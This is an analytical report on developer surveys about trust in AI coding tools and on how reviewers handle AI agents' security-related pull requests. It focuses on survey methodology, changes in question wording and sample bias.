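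The 31% that the 2026 results page uses as the starting point for a rise to 87% is harder to explain. It matches the 31.1% of developers with ten or more years' experience who trusted AI output in 2025, but there is no obvious reason to compare that group with everybody a year later. It also matches the 2024 figure for *distrust*. Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) describes distrust as up "from 31% last year", and someone may have copied the wrong number from there. Stack Overflow doesn't explain the figure, and neither match proves its source.

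The figures for other years have similar problems. Stack Overflow's *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023) gives trust as 48% in its headline but 42% in the text below. Stack Overflow's *Where developers feel AI coding tools are working* (2024) gives trust in 2024 as about 42%, but that figure covers only professional developers.

In the survey behind the 2025 press release, 75.3% of respondents chose "When I don't trust AI's answers" as a time they would still want help from another person if AI could do most coding tasks. The press release reports this as three quarters of users who "don't trust AI answers", but someone who rarely distrusts those answers could also choose that option.

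### Who answered the trust question

The trust question seems to have gone only to users of AI tools in 2024, but non-users also answered it in 2025. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question on use, and 61.8% of them, or about 37,600, used AI tools. The trust question got about as many answers, 37,302. In 2025, about 26,400 people said they used AI tools, but 33,244 answered the trust question, so at least 6,800 of those answers must have come from non-users.

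People who avoid AI tools probably trust them less, so adding them would lower the average even if no user's opinion had changed. The published figures set limits on how much. Users made up 78.5% of respondents in 2025. If no non-user trusted AI output, all the trusting answers came from users, and trust among users was:

**32.7 / 78.5 = 41.7%**

If non-users trusted AI tools as much as users did, 32.7% of users trusted them in 2025. Trust among users therefore fell by between one and ten points from 43.0% in 2024, unless non-users trusted the tools more than users did. By the same reasoning, between 31% and 46% of users distrusted the tools in 2025, up from 30%.

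The true figures are probably somewhere inside those ranges. If 10% of non-users trusted AI output and 70% distrusted it, then 39% of users trusted it and 39% distrusted it. Trust would then have fallen by four points and distrust risen by nearly nine, which is still a real change but a much smaller one than the headlines reported.

Even if trust among users did fall, individual developers may not have lost trust. Many people started using AI tools between the two surveys, and late adopters may be less enthusiastic than early ones. In the example above, if about 24% of the new users trusted the output, the share of all users who trusted it would drop from 43% to 39% without any existing user changing their mind.

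Another 2025 result is weaker evidence of a fall in trust than it appears, because the survey's answer options changed. In Shein's TechRepublic article *Stack Overflow* (2025), a Stack Overflow analyst says that 29% of developers thought AI tools could handle complex problems, down from 35%. But the 2025 survey added an answer for people who didn't know or didn't use AI for complex tasks, and 15.3% of professional developers chose it. Without them, 34.4% of professionals rated the tools good or very good at complex tasks in both years, while the share who rated them bad or very poor rose from 45% to 49%. This comparison is also imperfect, because some people may avoid AI for complex tasks after seeing it fail at them.

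Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers without names. Anyone can therefore make a more direct check by excluding respondents who don't use AI tools and calculating trust among the rest.

### Favourable attitudes, 2024 to 2025

The attitude question comes closest to a measure that runs through 2026, but the group answering it also changed. In 2024 it got 45,873 answers, about the number of respondents who used AI tools or planned to. In 2025 people with no such plans, who made up 16.2% of respondents, answered it too.

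Here the published figures allow a closer estimate, because Shein also reports attitudes by frequency of use. In 2025, 88% of daily users and 64% of weekly users had a favourable view. Daily users were 47.1% of respondents and weekly users 17.7%, so together they contributed:

**0.471 × 88 + 0.177 × 64 = 52.8 points**

Overall, 59.7% of respondents were favourable. Infrequent users, people planning to start, and people with no plans to start made up 35.2% of respondents. Only about 20% of them were favourable, which accounts for 6.9 points of the total.

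To match the 2024 survey, we have to exclude people with no plans to use AI. If none of them were favourable, the favourable share among everyone else was 59.7 / 83.8, or 71%. If 20% of them were, it was 67%. People with no plans to use AI are unlikely to have liked the tools more than infrequent users and planners did, so the comparable figure for 2025 is probably between 67% and 71%.

That is only one to five points below the 72% of 2024, whereas the published figures show a fall of 12 points. Most of the apparent fall comes from including people who did not want to use AI. Including them could also explain most of the rise in unfavourable views, from 6% to 20%. If everyone with no plans to use AI had an unfavourable view, the unfavourable share among the rest would be 5%.

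### The new trust question

The 2026 question begins "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" and no longer mentions accuracy. Its answer options describe when people trust AI, whereas the old options described how much they trust it.

| When respondents trust AI output | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
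| For low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

The share of developers who "trust AI" depends on which answers count as trust. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. The share rises to 22.9% when it includes those who trust AI for many tasks but not for important decisions, and to 87.2% (12,476 people) when it includes all four answers that express some kind of trust.

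Stack Overflow uses the last figure and calls it "a huge increase from 31% last year". It also says that 48% trust AI only for low-risk tasks that are easy to verify, but this merges two separate answers, since 48% chose easy verification and another 16.3% chose low-risk tasks.

The rise to 87% comes largely from the change in the question. A developer who thought AI output was often wrong would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same developer could say they trust the output when they can easily verify it, and so be counted in the 87%. In 2025, 19.6% of respondents *highly* distrusted AI output. If everyone else had been willing to trust it under some condition, about 80% would have said so had the new question been asked that year.

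The stricter figures aren't comparable with the old series either, so the difference between 33% in 2025 and 22.9% in 2026 doesn't show that trust fell again. Many people who somewhat trusted AI output in 2025 would also want to check it, and in 2026 they may have chosen the answer about verification. Each person could pick only one answer, even though a developer can both trust AI for many tasks and trust it only where checking is easy.

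The 6.6% also doesn't correspond to the 3.1% who highly trusted AI output in 2025. A developer might think the output is nearly always accurate and still keep important decisions to themselves, because they are responsible for the result. The 12.3% who don't trust AI for most work tasks are not comparable with the 46% who distrusted its accuracy, and the new question has no neutral answer.

The tools changed as well. Stack Overflow reports that 31% of respondents used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Letting an agent change several files takes more trust than accepting a suggested line, so even the old wording would have meant something different to many people by 2026.

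### Did attitudes improve in 2026?

The share with a favourable view rose from 60% to 62%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20% to 22%. Small changes to the answer labels, such as "favorable" becoming "somewhat favorable" and "indifferent" becoming "neutral", could have moved a few people from one answer to another.

Whether attitudes improved depends more on who was asked. If the question went to everyone, as in 2025, attitudes improved by about two points. If it went only to people who use AI, attitudes got worse, because the right comparison is with AI users in 2025, whose favourable share was between 67% and 76% based on the frequency figures.

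Few non-users seem to have answered the 2026 survey's AI questions. Only 74 people said they were unsure about trusting AI or didn't use it, although 21.5% of respondents had been non-users the year before. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also shows 16,664 answers to a question about where people look for information, about 2,200 more than to the attitude question. Non-users may have skipped the AI questions, or people may have given up before reaching them. The results page labels the attitude figures "All Respondents", but the 2024 page put the same label on questions that only users had answered.

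Comparing only daily users avoids most of this uncertainty. Their favourable share fell from 88% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. Stack Overflow presents the 71% as good news because it is higher than the 62% for everyone. The group of daily users also changed between the two years. Some people who had become daily users by 2026 may have started because an employer expected it, and they would lower the favourable share even if nobody had become less keen. But a 17-point drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that more use has made developers more positive.

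Some other evidence suggests that distrust persists. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports on a smaller survey from early 2026, in which lack of trust in the results was the top barrier to learning with AI, cited by 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users.

The 2026 figure for use is not directly comparable with those from earlier years. The 2026 survey asked people whether they used "AI tools or AI agents" in their "role at work", and had them tick each kind of tool they used. The list may remind people of tools they would otherwise forget, while the words "at work" exclude hobby projects. The survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so for 2026 Our World in Data switched to counting people who create code as a primary part of their job.

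### Who takes the survey

Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers, not a random sample. In its notes on the 2024 survey, Stack Overflow says it recruited mainly through messages on its site, blog posts, emails, banner ads and social media, so its most engaged users were more likely to notice the survey. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, reports the same for 2025.

This could bias the results on AI in particular, since AI tools answer many of the questions that people used to take to the site. In an invented example, 60 of 100 developers like AI tools and 40 don't. If half of those who like them stop visiting the site, the survey can reach 30 people who like AI and 40 who don't. The favourable share drops from 60% to 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. In 2026, 64% of the real survey's respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions, which is some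 reason to worry about this bias.

The number of responses to Stack Overflow's survey fell by 37% between 2025 and 2026, and by about two thirds from 2023. With 30,903 responses, random error is still tiny, but the people who stopped responding may differ from those who stayed. For example, the share of respondents who work in an organisation of one rose from 4% to 10% in 2026. Stack Overflow has heard of people building companies alone with AI agents, and if more of them took part, the sample would have become more favourable to AI.

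Overall trust can also change from one year to the next because the mix of respondents' countries changes. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), trust in AI output ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany, and India supplied 7.2% of respondents. If India had supplied 15%, with the other countries keeping their relative sizes, overall trust would have been about 35% instead of 33%.

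Many respondents also leave before the AI questions. The share who answered the question on AI use fell from 93% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and in 2026, 47% answered the question on attitudes to AI. The questionnaire grew from 62 questions in 2025 to 103 in 2026, and Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) acknowledges that it is long. People with strong opinions about AI may be more willing to keep going.

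The company also has an interest in how people read the results. It sells its archive of answers to AI developers as a way to make their products more trustworthy, and its chief executive argues in the 2025 press release that AI needs "a trusted human intelligence layer", which the company offers. This is a reason to read the headlines carefully, though not to doubt the counts. For example, the "all time low" in the title of that press release was the lowest result in three surveys.

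### Other surveys of developers

The trend is hard to check against other surveys because they define trust differently or reach different people. DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams work, asks more directly about code. According to its *Survey Questions*, DORA has asked respondents about the last three months: "how much did you trust the quality of the output from AI-generated ...". The possible answers are "not at all", "a little", "somewhat", "a lot" and "a great deal".

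DORA's scale offers only degrees of trust, with no answer for distrust. A developer who chose "somewhat distrust" on Stack Overflow's scale might choose "a little" on DORA's. Counting everyone above "not at all" as trusting would include that person, while counting only the top two answers would leave out people who trust AI code "somewhat". So one could report high or low trust from the same answers, much as with Stack Overflow's 2026 question. "Quality" is also broader than "accuracy", since code can give the right result and still be hard to maintain or easy to attack.

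JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, does more than Stack Overflow to make its sample representative. Its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) is based on answers from 24,534 developers between April and June 2025. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and use of its own products. For example, if a country supplies 10% of the answers but has 5% of the world's developers, each answer from there counts half. JetBrains also removed suspicious responses, such as those completed too fast, according to its methodology page, *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025). Stack Overflow removes people who fail an attention check, but the percentages on its 2026 page are unweighted.

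Weighting would remove much of the effect of having more respondents from India one year than the next, but it can't correct for traits that JetBrains didn't measure. If developers who dislike AI are more likely to answer than similar developers who like it, they will be over-represented within every country and programming language. JetBrains acknowledges that some bias towards its own users may remain.

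The Solidity project's 2025 survey found about as much distrust as Stack Overflow's survey of a broader group of developers that year. Solidity is a language for writing programs that run on blockchains, where a mistake can lose users' money. Among the Solidity respondents, 88% used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output, compared with 79% and 46% in Stack Overflow's survey. This agreement makes it more plausible that distrust was widespread among developers in 2025, but data from a single year can't show whether it had grown.

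The wording of a question can affect the results more than the choice of survey. When Stack Overflow's 2024 survey asked what challenges respondents' companies or teams faced in using AI tools, 66% ticked a lack of trust in the output. Only 30% of AI users said they distrusted the accuracy of the output themselves. The first question offered a list of possible problems and covered the whole team, so respondents could tick the box because of one sceptical colleague.

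### Trust in security

Most of these questions are about accuracy, quality or usefulness. A developer could reasonably trust an AI tool to write working code but not secure code, and an answer about "accuracy" would not show that difference.

The 2025 survey came closest to asking about security in a question on AI agents. Of 28,930 respondents, 81% agreed that they had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using agents, and 56% agreed strongly. That question covers risks such as an agent sending a company's files to an outside server, not flaws in the code the agent writes. Even more respondents, 87%, were concerned about the accuracy of agents' information. Both figures may be somewhat inflated, because it is easy to agree with a ready-made statement of concern.

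Asked when they would still want help from another person in a future with more capable AI, 61.7% of respondents ticked "When I have ethical or security concerns about code". This option does concern code, but it combines security with ethics, and the question doesn't measure how often people have such concerns. Stack Overflow asked neither question in the same form in 2024, so the answers don't show a trend. None of the questions described here measures whether developers trust AI tools to write secure code.

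## Why do developers use tools they distrust, and do they check the code?

The most likely reason developers use AI tools they distrust is that the tools can save time, or seem to, even when their output is often wrong. Late adopters, pressure from employers and harder tasks may also contribute, but there is little evidence for any of them. Most developers say they check AI-written code, though far fewer say they always do. In one set of pull requests written by AI agents, reviewers merged changes with security warnings about as often as changes without them.

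### Useful without being reliable

In an invented example, a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand. An AI draft takes two minutes to request and eight to check, and 40% of drafts need another 15 minutes of repair. The average time with AI is:

**2 + 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 16 minutes**

A developer in this position could reasonably distrust the output and still use the tool every day. But if a proper check took 22 minutes instead of eight, the tool would save no time, so a busy developer has a reason to check less. A security flaw that a quick check misses doesn't add to the 16 minutes, because the harm comes later and often falls on somebody else.

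Surveys suggest that many developers find AI coding tools both helpful and flawed. Black Duck, which sells software security tools, commissioned a survey of 831 software engineers and operations staff in March 2026. AI assistants reportedly improved productivity or release speed for 92% of teams, and 90% reportedly had problems with AI-generated code. If both figures cover the same teams, at least 82% had both experiences.

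Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) had similar results. Sonar, which sells software that checks code, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025, mostly software engineers, who had used AI at work in the past year. Of these, 82% agreed that AI helped them code faster and 61% agreed that it often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable", so at least 43% must have agreed with both.

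The most common complaint in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey was also about code that nearly works. According to Waters, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Stack Overflow's blog post swaps the two figures, probably by mistake. Code that is almost right can still be a useful starting point, but its mistakes are harder to notice than those in code that fails at once.

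Developers spend some of the time they save finding those mistakes. A developer quoted in DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* spends less time writing code but "more time babysitting the AI". In Sonar's survey, 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less.

### Do developers know how much time they save?

People's estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude models.

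Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, and that interval also included zero. METR warned that these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

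The slowdown in the first trial is therefore weak evidence about current tools. The trial is still useful because it shows how badly developers can misjudge their own speed. Even after doing the work, their estimates differed from METR's measurements by almost 40 percentage points. Developers who feel faster with a tool have a reason to keep using it, whether or not it saves time. Security is even harder to judge from experience, because a program with a security flaw can run normally for years.

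The same problem affects surveys that ask about hours saved. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools were becoming more capable during that time, so they are unlikely to have become that much less useful. Developers may have started to count the time they spend on corrections, or a different mix of people may have answered.

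### Late adopters and pressure from employers

Less enthusiastic late adopters could explain why daily users' favourable share in Stack Overflow's surveys fell from 88% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. Suppose that everyone who was a daily user in 2025 stayed one and kept the same opinion, and that the newcomers were as unenthusiastic as the people who had rarely or never used AI, about 20% of whom were favourable. Newcomers would then have to make up a quarter of all daily users in 2026:

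**0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 20 = 71**

Daily users were 47% of respondents in 2025, so their share would have had to rise to about 63% for newcomers alone to explain the fall, or higher if the newcomers were more favourable than assumed. This is possible because daily use of agents grew quickly, but it requires a very large group of reluctant newcomers. Some existing users probably became less keen too, unless the change in who took the survey explains the fall.

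Some developers may use AI tools they distrust because their employers require it. Sauce Labs' *The enterprise AI code verification crisis* (2026), based on a survey of 400 American executives and engineering leaders, describes leaders pushing for adoption while testing lags. Sauce Labs sells testing software, so it has an interest in that finding. A survey of managers also can't show how many developers would stop using AI if they were free to.

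Sonar's survey provides some evidence that much of the use is voluntary. Of the people who used ChatGPT for software tasks at work, 52% did so through a personal account, and probably few of them had been told to use it. Only 17% of Copilot users had a personal account, while 78% used one approved by their employer. Employers can approve a tool without requiring it, so pressure from employers could explain very little of Copilot's use or a good deal of it.

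### Does using AI lower a person's trust?

Daily users of AI view it more favourably than weekly users do, and both groups view it far more favourably than people who rarely use it. This doesn't show that use improves opinions, because people who like a tool use it more. Experience might still teach people what the tools get wrong, and a person can become keener on a tool while learning to trust it less.

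Years of programming experience are a poor substitute for experience with AI, and the results are mixed. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, developers with at least ten years' experience trusted AI output almost as often as everyone else. Sonar found larger differences, but not all in the same direction:

| Share who agree or report | Up to 10 years' experience | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable | 66% | 48% |
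| Reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing people's code | 40% | 29% |
| AI is very or extremely effective at changing existing features | 45% | 34% |

The most experienced developers complain less about unreliable code but are also less impressed by AI's work on existing programs. Sonar suggests that they may choose tasks for AI more carefully, or feel confident of catching its mistakes. If that confidence is misplaced, they could be complaining less because they miss some of the mistakes.

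Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence, but they are rare. *Dear Diary* (Butler et al., 2024) combined a randomised trial with a three-week diary study at a large software company. Regular use made developers see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable, but it did not change their views on whether AI-written code was trustworthy. This fits the idea that people can value a tool without relying on its output. However, the study was short and took place before coding agents were common. METR followed its returning developers for longer, but the published results cover only their speed, not their trust.

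### Are developers giving AI harder tasks?

Trust could also fall because people use the tools for harder tasks. Suppose a developer trusts AI output on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a fifth of the work to half, the developer will trust 55% of the output instead of 70%, even though the tool is no worse. Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools* interprets the 2025 results this way, arguing that the tools aren't good enough for the tasks people increasingly give them.

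Developers certainly use AI for work it doesn't do especially well, as Sonar's figures show.

| Task | Teams using AI for it | Users who find it very or extremely effective |
|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 74% | 74% |
| Explaining existing code | 78% | 66% |
| Helping to write new code | 90% | 55% |
| Debugging | 65% | 44% |
| Restructuring or optimising existing code | 72% | 43% |
| Adding to or changing existing features | 76% | 42% |

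About as many teams use AI to change existing features as to write documentation, although its rating for changing features is much lower. In the same survey, 58% said their teams used AI for business-critical or mission-critical services. The second column of figures leaves out people who find AI only moderately effective, so a low rating doesn't mean that most users find it useless.

All these answers come from one month, so they don't show that the tasks people give AI have become harder. The growth of agents makes this likely, because people give agents whole tasks. But Stack Overflow's respondents also rated AI slightly lower on complex tasks in 2025 than in 2024. A shift from easy to complex tasks can't fully explain that drop, unless the tasks people call complex also became harder.

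### Why two trends don't show a cause

More developers used AI in 2025 than in 2024, and a smaller share trusted its output. It is tempting to conclude that using AI lowers trust, but the opposite could be true. Suppose that a year of bad publicity lowers every developer's trust by ten points, while starting to use AI raises a person's trust by five. If use grows from 60% to 80% of developers, average trust changes by:

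**−10 + 0.2 × 5 = −9 points**

Use has risen and trust has fallen, but people who started using AI may still trust it more than they otherwise would. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same developers the same question about trust before and after they start using AI, and compare them with developers who don't start.

Insecure code is also a doubtful cause of the distrust. Stack Overflow's question about trust was about accuracy, and developers mostly complain about code that doesn't quite work. When Sonar asked how AI had made technical debt worse, 53% chose code that looked correct but was unreliable, and only 17% chose more security vulnerabilities. When Sonar asked about improvements, 18% said AI had reduced vulnerabilities.

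In Sonar's survey, 47% of developers were very or extremely concerned that AI would introduce new or subtle vulnerabilities, and 57% were that concerned about exposing company or customer data. These worries are much more common than reports of actual harm. Developers may be worried by flaws they have only read about, or they may not have noticed the flaws in their own code, in which case those flaws can't have lowered their trust.

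### What developers say about checking

Three surveys asked about checking AI-generated code, each in a different way. The first is by Cloudsmith, which sells a service for storing and distributing software packages (Williams, 2025, *Nearly half of developers say over 50% of code is AI-generated*). The second is by Sonar. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the third with sponsorship from CodeRabbit (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

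| Source | Respondents | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 307 software professionals in the US and UK who use AI, 2025 | Cloudsmith | 67% review AI code before every deployment |
| Sonar | 1,149 AI users worldwide, October 2025 | Sonar | 48% completely agree that they always check AI code before committing it |
| Kerner | 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 2026 | CodeRabbit | 82% say developers manually review most or all AI code before merging it |

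The surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 48% to 82% doesn't show that checking has become more common. Sonar asked about people's own habits and counted only those who completely agreed that they "always" check. Another 27% seem to have agreed somewhat, which would bring the total to 75%. LeadDev asked about developers in general, and "most" is easier to agree with than "always". The three questions also cover different stages of the work, and a developer might commit code unread, knowing that a colleague will review it before it is merged.

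All three sponsors sell products that help companies manage or check code, so they benefit if companies think their current checks are inadequate. People may also exaggerate how carefully they work, so the true rates may be lower than reported.

A review can also be too shallow to find a security flaw. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. An unsafe database query is the kind of detail such a review would miss. The maintainer of Data Formulator read Copilot's work closely but did not comment on the unsafe table name.

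Reviewers also have more to read. Kerner reports that 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown, and half said each developer was opening at least 25% more of them. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how much of the system a change could affect. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a study that found verification "has not kept pace". This can happen even if a team checks more code than before. If it writes three times as much and reviews twice as much, the share it reviews falls by a third.

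In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. Verifying flagged problems removes false alarms but doesn't find flaws the tool missed.

### Does distrust lead to more checking?

Survey-wide percentages are not enough to determine why developers use tools they distrust or whether those developers check the code. Sonar's headline figure is that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to work correctly, but this includes everyone who did not completely agree that they trusted it. At least a fifth of respondents agreed to some degree. Only 4% fully trusted the code and 48% firmly said they always checked it, so at least 48% neither fully trusted it nor firmly said they always checked it. These developers may be careless, or they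 may check only the code they think is risky.

Distrust can make people hold code back. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) describes a survey of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners in which 35% said they would not ship AI-generated code because they couldn't assess the risk. Yet in the Sauce Labs survey, 83% of organisations were running production code that was more than 10% AI-generated. The surveys reached different people, but the simplest explanation for both results is that many of the 35% refuse some AI-generated code and ship the rest.

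In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into wording their requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. But the experiment did not assign participants a level of trust. People who know more about security may both distrust the assistant and write safer code, so the distrust itself may have made no difference. Participants who were confident in insecure code had little reason to check it.

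### How reviewers treat agents' security work

Repository records show what reviewers did with particular changes. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in public projects with at least 100 stars, mostly between April and September 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the 2,598 matches, and kept the 1,293 that were about security, such as repairs to vulnerabilities or new login features. These pull requests do not necessarily contain flaws.

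Of the closed pull requests from AI agents, maintainers merged 61.5% of those related to security and 77.3% of the others. The security-related ones stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, compared with about seven minutes for the rest, and received more than twice as many comments. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people review agents' work more closely when it concerns security.

Most of the difference in merge rates, however, comes from which agents did the work.

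| Agent | Security-related merged | Others merged | Median time open, security-related | Median time open, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |

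Codex opened about two thirds of the ordinary pull requests but less than a quarter of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged nearly everything it proposed. If the ordinary pull requests had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security-related ones, maintainers would have merged about 64% of them. The gap in merge rates between the two groups would then be three or four points instead of 16.

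Size has a similar effect. Siddiq and colleagues measured size by description length, and found no significant difference in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests when descriptions were short or medium. Among pull requests with long descriptions, maintainers merged 53.4% of the security-related ones and 60.2% of the others. Giving the ordinary pull requests the same mix of description lengths as the security-related ones reduces the overall gap to about five points. The two adjustments overlap because Codex also wrote the shortest descriptions.

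The researchers also examined 634 security-related pull requests that people had written in some of the same projects. Maintainers merged 79.2% of these, compared with 83.5% of people's other pull requests, a gap of 4.3 points. Siddiq and colleagues say the gap is 3.7 times as large for agents, but they base this on the agents' unadjusted gap of 16 points. After either adjustment, the agents' gap is about the same as the human one, so there is little reason in these data to think that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security work.

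Maintainers merged 79.2% of people's security-related pull requests and 61.5% of agents'. They may distrust agents, or the agents' changes may have been larger or worse. People's pull requests stayed open longer than agents', with a median of seven hours, which is hard to explain if reviewers were simply scrutinizing agents' work more.

The longer wait for security work is a more robust result than the lower merge rate because it holds for every agent. But waiting time doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the code. A pull request that stays open for a day may have had only ten minutes of attention. A developer who asks Codex for a change can also inspect it before opening the pull request, so even one that closes in a minute may have been read carefully. These records don't include that earlier checking.

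### Flawed security changes that reviewers merged

Rabbi and Turzo looked at the code itself. They searched the same 33,596 pull requests with different terms and had a language model confirm the matches, which left 675 security-related pull requests. They then ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one security warning.

Their results for each agent can be added up to show what happened to these changes.

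| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new security warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14.4% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13.2% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 23.5% |

Rejected changes did not have warnings more often than merged ones, which suggests that reviewers were not catching these problems. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest filtering effect, and some of the open pull requests may have stalled because a reviewer noticed a problem. But even if every open pull request had been rejected, only 16.5% of rejected changes would have had warnings.

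Review looks more effective when warnings are counted instead of pull requests. Rejected Copilot changes contained 289 of the 306 warnings about search patterns that can run for a very long time. Rabbi and Turzo interpret this as evidence that such flaws lead to rejection, but the 289 warnings came from at most 15 pull requests. One rejected pull request in the study had 109 warnings, and a change with that many may have had other problems that were easier to see.

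Rabbi and Turzo found that many pull requests failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as inactivity or missing tests. In their statistical model, a person or account whose earlier pull requests had all been merged had about ten times the odds of success of one with none merged. Relying on this record saves reviewers time but does not replace reading the code.

Semgrep's mistakes make the comparison less certain. Only about half of its warnings were correct in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, so some of the 51 merged changes were probably harmless, and the reviewers may have been right to accept them. Flaws in others may have been fixed later, as Liu and colleagues found for most of the issues they tracked after AI-signed commits.
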